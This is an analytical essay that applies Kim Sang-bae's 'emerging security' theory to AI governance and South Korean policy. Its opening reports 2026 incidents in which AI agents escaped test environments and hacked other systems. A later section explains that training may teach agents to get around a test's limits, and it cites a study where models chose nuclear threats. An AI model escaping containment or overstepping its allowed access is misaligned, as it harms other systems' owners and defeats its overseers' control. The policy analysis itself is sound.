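In 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Kim Jun-yeon and Park had warned in March 2024 that programs able to keep working towards a goal without human help were about to arrive. Applying Kim Sang-bae's scheme to these incidents goes beyond his own texts.

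The number of incidents does not seem to have mattered much. Disclosures by two companies were enough to interest the Commission, presumably because a single escape shows that escape is possible. The number of runs matters more for what happens next. If an agent leaves its test environment once in every million runs, a company that carries out ten million runs should expect about ten escapes. A regulator that knows the rate can calculate this in advance instead of waiting for incidents to accumulate.

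The linkages are easier to see. A problem with a company's internal testing became a security problem for the owners of the other systems, and then a legal problem. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. That dispute is a fairly good sign that the case has reached the linkage threshold, because the Act mainly covers products and the accident happened before there was a product.

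Whether the incidents are geopolitical depends on how one reads Kim. It seems better to say that a regulator enforcing a general law has not crossed the geopolitical threshold. Kim does count competition over norms between the United States, China and the European Union as part of the contest over AI. But if that made a European investigation of two American companies geopolitical, almost any European action against an American technology company would qualify, and the threshold would exclude very little. The incidents could still become geopolitical if the US government treated the investigation as an attack on American industry and retaliated, or if one of the hacked systems turned out to belong to a rival state.

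In the same slides, Kim asked what an "AI crisis" would do to South Korea. He was thinking of something like the Huawei dispute, in which Washington pressed its allies to side against a Chinese company. The 2026 incidents are a different type of crisis because they began with the behaviour of the systems themselves.

### Why a system would misbehave

Kim's scheme describes how harm spreads once something has gone wrong, but not why an AI system would do harm in the first place. This gap matters much more for AI than for his other examples. Virologists can explain influenza, and hackers have ordinary motives such as money. But a modern AI system learns its behaviour in training rather than following rules engineers wrote line by line, so the people who built it may not know why it did a particular thing.

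Kim's slides on autonomous weapons account for an attacker or a bug, but an agent can misbehave without either. If training rewarded it for finishing tasks, it may have learned to get around obstacles, including the limits of a test. Or people may have caused the problem by giving it careless instructions or building a weak test environment. "Accidental autonomy" is the closest term for the problem, but it describes the confusion of the people in charge and doesn't specify the cause.

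The remedy depends on the cause. A stronger test environment would help in all of these cases, at least for a while, but only a change in training would address a system's learned tendency to look for ways out of it.

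## What Kim proposes that states should do

Kim thinks emerging threats are too varied to prepare for with a single chain of command, as an army can for a hostile neighbour that stays more or less the same. Near the end of his Tokyo lecture, he said governments should fit their methods to the type of threat, plan for recovery as well as defence, and find a way to coordinate the whole effort. He gave each idea only a few sentences, so they are closer to an outline than a policy.

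### Governance types, resilience and meta-governance

Kim starts with the role of the state. The state takes the lead in military security, but he says its role in dealing with emerging threats still has to be worked out and will vary. One of his slides pairs types of threat with models of governance, but he didn't discuss the pairs.

Kim Hyun-jung's division of risks into gradual or sudden, and limited or unlimited, suggests how states could match responses to risks. A fire at a chemical plant is sudden and limited, so it needs one commander who can order an evacuation. Antibiotic resistance is gradual and has no clear limit. No single authority could stop it, because doctors, farmers and drug companies in many countries would have to change their habits over decades. A computer worm is a harder case because it requires a commander's speed, but private companies own most of the machines.

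Kim says that no country has a system suited to every threat, so it matters whether a country can recover when one strikes. He calls this ability resilience, and he wants governments to combine it with prevention and treatment. The idea follows from his comparison of cyber defence to a net full of holes. If some attacks are bound to get through, a government should spend money on backups as well as on defences.

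Japan's policy on supply chains, as Suzuki described it to the same forum, is a practical example. Japan wants to stockpile rare earths, buy from more countries, and buy equipment for its telephone networks, banks and transport only from suppliers it trusts. Suzuki said this is difficult because governments set the strategy but companies have to carry it out, and a company that relies less on China may lose Chinese customers.

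Recovery has to include some repair of whatever made the crisis possible, which Kim's definition leaves out. A hospital that restores exactly the system that hackers broke into also restores the weakness they used, so getting back to normal is sometimes the wrong aim.

If each threat has its own model of governance, someone has to fit the models together. Kim calls this meta-governance and admits that how to do it is a further problem. It matters most at the linkage threshold. For example, if hackers shut down several hospitals while the health ministry is managing an outbreak, someone must decide whether the ministry stays in charge. Within one country, the president's office could decide. But Kim also wants meta-governance for Northeast Asia and the world, where no such office exists and coordination would depend on the consent of rival states.

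### Emerging peace

Kim says that research on security has developed over the past twenty or thirty years but research on peace has not. In his view, people discuss new kinds of danger but keep an old idea of peace, which the Norwegian scholar Johan Galtung called negative peace, meaning the absence of fighting. Northeast Asia is at peace by that standard, but Kim thinks the standard hides conflicts that are building up and could suddenly break out. He wants people to look at peace in less visible areas as well as the obvious ones, and he calls this "emerging peace". His example is the internet, where governments that seem to cooperate offline are competing out of sight.

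Kim compared the region to a pupil still struggling with yesterday's homework while tomorrow's piles up. He suggested that South Korea and Japan draw up a checklist of future problems they could solve together.

Kim Soong-bae of Pukyong National University, another speaker at the forum, defended negative peace. He said that Japan and South Korea quarrel, but if there is no physical tension between them, that alone is very valuable. The two views are compatible, since one can value the absence of war and still look for signs of trouble.

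It is harder to say what emerging peace adds to the work of Galtung, who also had a concept of positive peace, the removal of the injustices that lead to violence. Kim puts more emphasis on how conflict builds up over time. But he presented the content and conditions of emerging peace as questions for research that Korean scholars had begun only the year before, so governments could not yet do much with the concept.

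### Timely and inflated warnings

If governments look for dangers that are not yet visible, people will claim to see all sorts of them, which invites hypersecuritization. Kim thinks social media makes this worse, since it spread rumours about Covid-19 so widely that an "infodemic" accompanied the pandemic. He doesn't object to an appropriate degree of securitization, but he doesn't say how to judge what is appropriate.

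The first two thresholds at least suggest questions to ask about a warning: how many incidents there have been, whether the number is rising, which other systems would fail, and through what connection. The geopolitical threshold does not help with this, because great powers can quarrel over an exaggerated threat as easily as over a real one.

Kim's idea of X-events makes even the question about incidents less useful. If the worst threats lie outside past experience, a lack of incidents doesn't count against a warning, and whoever gives the warning can always reply that the build-up is hidden. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a warning was justified. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting the way computers stored dates, and then very little went wrong. That could mean the warnings were inflated or that people acted on them in time.

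Kim's questions can also be applied to warnings about AI. *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, a 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that even low-risk AI systems can become serious threats to national security if people misuse them deliberately or systematically. This fits Kim's theory that small risks can turn into large ones, but one could say the same of email or lorries. The commentary doesn't give a number of cases or name a system that would fail, so the claim looks inflated when judged by Kim's questions. The commentary's better evidence is Google's report that more than 57 state-backed hacking groups use AI. That count can be repeated next year, although it measures the number of groups and not the damage they do.

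Jun Bong-Geun, a specialist in nuclear policy, raises a harder case in Say Hi Korean's *한국, AI·신흥기술 시대 ‘글로벌 책임 강국’으로* (2026). Jun cites a study in which AI models, applied to decisions in nuclear crises, often threatened or chose to use nuclear weapons, and feels that the world of the *Terminator* films is suddenly becoming real. There are no real incidents to count. The question about connections is more useful, because the danger depends on whether any armed force uses a model for advice on such decisions. If one does, or plans to, the warning is timely. An official can therefore use Kim's scheme to decide what to find out, but not how worried to be.

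Someone still has to make that judgement, and South Korea has a system for judging other risks. According to the OECD, the National Disaster Management Research Institute uses experts and large data sets to look for early signs of new dangers, and a multidisciplinary committee reviews the findings. The government set this up after events such as the 2022 crowd crush in Itaewon, a district of Seoul. A similar committee for AI would help, especially if its members had nothing to gain from a larger security budget.

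### The room for middle powers

A middle power is a country with some international influence but much less than the United States or China. Kim believes such countries have more room to act on emerging security than on military matters, and that South Korea should use it. He doesn't explain why, but presumably a country can contribute a good epidemic plan or a technical standard without having a large army.

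His December 2024 slides apply this to AI in three ways. South Korea could act as a broker between closed AI systems, such as those of OpenAI and Google, and open ones, such as those of Meta and Alibaba. It could join with developing countries, for instance on AI models for languages with few speakers. And it could help write rules that both Western and non-Western states accept. The brokerage idea is clever because open systems come from both sides of the rivalry between the United States and China. Meta is American and Alibaba is Chinese, so a Korean company could work with open systems without choosing between the two countries.

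At the Tokyo forum, Lim asked how South Korea and Japan should deal with the United States, an ally that looks less reliable and pursues its own interests very pragmatically. Kim replied that neither country wants to be a subordinate in an order that Washington designs. He thought they could speak together for an Indo-Pacific order that benefits all its members, and that they should also improve their relations with China.

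Kim himself doubts how much room South Korea has left to maneuver. In a December 2023 article for the Software Policy and Research Institute, he wrote that for more than ten years the country's strategy had assumed a cooperative world in which it could look for niches and partners. He now sees the United States and China building rival "platforms", a term he extends from digital services to groups of states. Countries draw closer to others on the same platform, and working with both sides becomes harder. He also criticizes the Korean government and Korean companies for looking only at their home market.

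The pandemic gives some support to these doubts. Two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Cha (2020) wrote in *‘코로나 19’를 통해 본 ‘新안보’와 국제질서* that one might have expected states to cooperate, since no state had intended the harm and any could be a victim. Instead they blamed each other for the outbreak, restricted travel and were slow to share accurate information.

Middle powers may therefore have the most room to act before a problem crosses the geopolitical threshold, and lose much of it afterwards. If so, South Korea should act early, and on AI it is already late by Kim's account. Its record so far fits this, since a middle power can bring the great powers together but can't make them agree for long. In May 2024 South Korea held an international summit on AI safety and announced the Seoul Declaration. CSIS notes that the United States and Britain refused to sign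 the declaration of the next summit, held in Paris in 2025.

### Digital statecraft

Kim and Shin Seung-hyu published an article on "digital statecraft" in the first 2026 issue of *국제정치논총*, a Korean journal of international relations. Kim had already used the term in December 2024. They use "statecraft" to mean both how a government runs its own country and how it acts abroad. They contrast this with research on national strategy, which they say mostly treats foreign policy as a series of transactions. They want states to help shape the new international order as well.

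The article divides digital statecraft into reading the times (*doksi*, 讀時), self-strengthening (*jagang*, 自强), and making use of one's position in a network of relationships (*yongse*, 用勢). For South Korea, this means understanding the geopolitics of AI, building up its own AI capacity, and finding a better position between the United States and China. Nineteenth-century Chinese reformers used the same characters for "self-strengthening" as a slogan for their attempt to catch up with the West.

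In the 2024 slides, Kim wants South Korea to develop its own Korean-language AI and domestic platforms that use local data. He rates the country sixth in the world in AI technology, but says that Koreans make little use of AI and that too many specialists go abroad. He calls AI a "game of scale" in which national capacity alone will not be enough.

This advice is hard to reconcile with a theory that began with viruses and other dangers that nobody directs. Countries have reason to help each other against a shared risk, but a contest over AI capacity gives them reason to get ahead of each other. If every government follows the advice, the rivalry grows, and under Kim's own idea of reduction, rivalry can cause dormant risks to emerge.

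Kim has a good defence, though. A country can't recover from a failure it doesn't understand, and it may struggle to investigate an AI system that a foreign company controls. Kim makes a related argument, which he calls the emerging security perspective, that South Korea needs its own AI capacity partly to counter AI-driven cyber attacks and false information. Dependence on a foreign supplier is also a latent risk that could cause harm if the two governments quarrel, so reducing it is a form of prevention. And a country needs some expertise before others will accept it as a broker. CSIS similarly argues that South Korea needs a certain level of AI and cyber defence to remain a useful alliance partner.

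The defence works for some kinds of capacity but not others. One test is whether South Korea would still want the capacity if it had no rivals. It would still want people who can test AI systems, detect attacks and keep hospitals running when a system fails, but it would have much less reason to care about its world ranking. Wider use of AI may even weaken security. In 2024, South Korea's National AI Committee aimed for 70 per cent of industry and 95 per cent of the public sector to use AI by 2030. That may be good for the economy, but it also means more systems that can fail and more connections between them.

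### South Korean policy

South Korea's government already uses the English phrase "emerging security", as in the World Emerging Security Forum, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs launched in 2021. The third forum, in December 2023, dealt with cyberspace and new technologies, and about 1,500 people took part. The foreign minister, Park Jin, spoke about disinformation and North Korea's exploitation of cryptocurrency. Experts at a round table said that rules for AI should take account of its connections with other emerging security fields, a view close to Kim's idea of linkage.

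In Korean, however, the event is called the *Segye Sinanbo Forum* (세계신안보포럼), which uses the word for "new security" rather than Kim's *sinheung anbo*. The theme of the sixth forum, on 9 September 2026, was "Emerging Technology: Risks and Opportunities". Jun's column, published just beforehand, listed AI, drones, low-orbit space technology, nuclear deterrence and strategic stability as topics. Several of these were military matters from the start, so the programme fits the ministry's term better than Kim's. Jun also proposed turning the annual forum into a "Seoul Emerging Security Process" that would produce international rules.

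Koreans mix the terms *sinanbo* and *sinheung anbo*, so one can't infer much from which one a writer uses. Jun uses *sinanbo* for the forum and *sinheung anbo* for nuclear terrorism in the same column. In April 2017 Chung Haejoo gave a paper at a conference on *sinanbo* held by Seoul National University's Institute of International Affairs, which Kim later headed. Kim's work came before the forum, so he could have influenced it, but neither the ministry's account of the 2023 meeting nor Jun's column mentions him. The shared English phrase is weak evidence of his influence, because Hong, Cho and Cho had also used it to translate *sinanbo* in 2019.

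For AI, the government set up a National AI Security Consultative Group in March 2025. According to CSIS, the National Security Office has overall control, and the National Intelligence Service, which oversees the country's cyber security, leads the coordination between ministries. In Kim's terms, this is an attempt at meta-governance. In 2025, CSIS found that ministries and working groups in the wider system operated in parallel with unclear roles, and that the AI Safety Research Institute had 14 staff for a very long list of duties.

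South Korea's main AI law is the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. It promotes the industry and sets strict safety requirements for "high impact" systems, those likely to have a significant effect on people's lives, safety or rights. Article 4 excludes uses of AI for national defence and security. Such exemptions are common, and the EU's AI Act has one. CSIS was worried that no other Korean law gave a clear basis for those uses. It also noted that the Act doesn't contain the word "cybersecurity" or any specific measures against hacking.

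Article 4 draws a legal boundary between safety and security, but Kim's theory is about problems that cross it. A chatbot that leaks a company's files is a matter for civilian regulators. If the files turn out to describe a missile factory, the intelligence service will want to take over, and someone needs to decide beforehand when that happens and who informs whom. The consultative group is the obvious body to write such a rule. But an intelligence service has a professional interest in finding threats, so letting it decide when a civilian problem becomes a security problem makes the hypersecuritization Kim warns about more likely.
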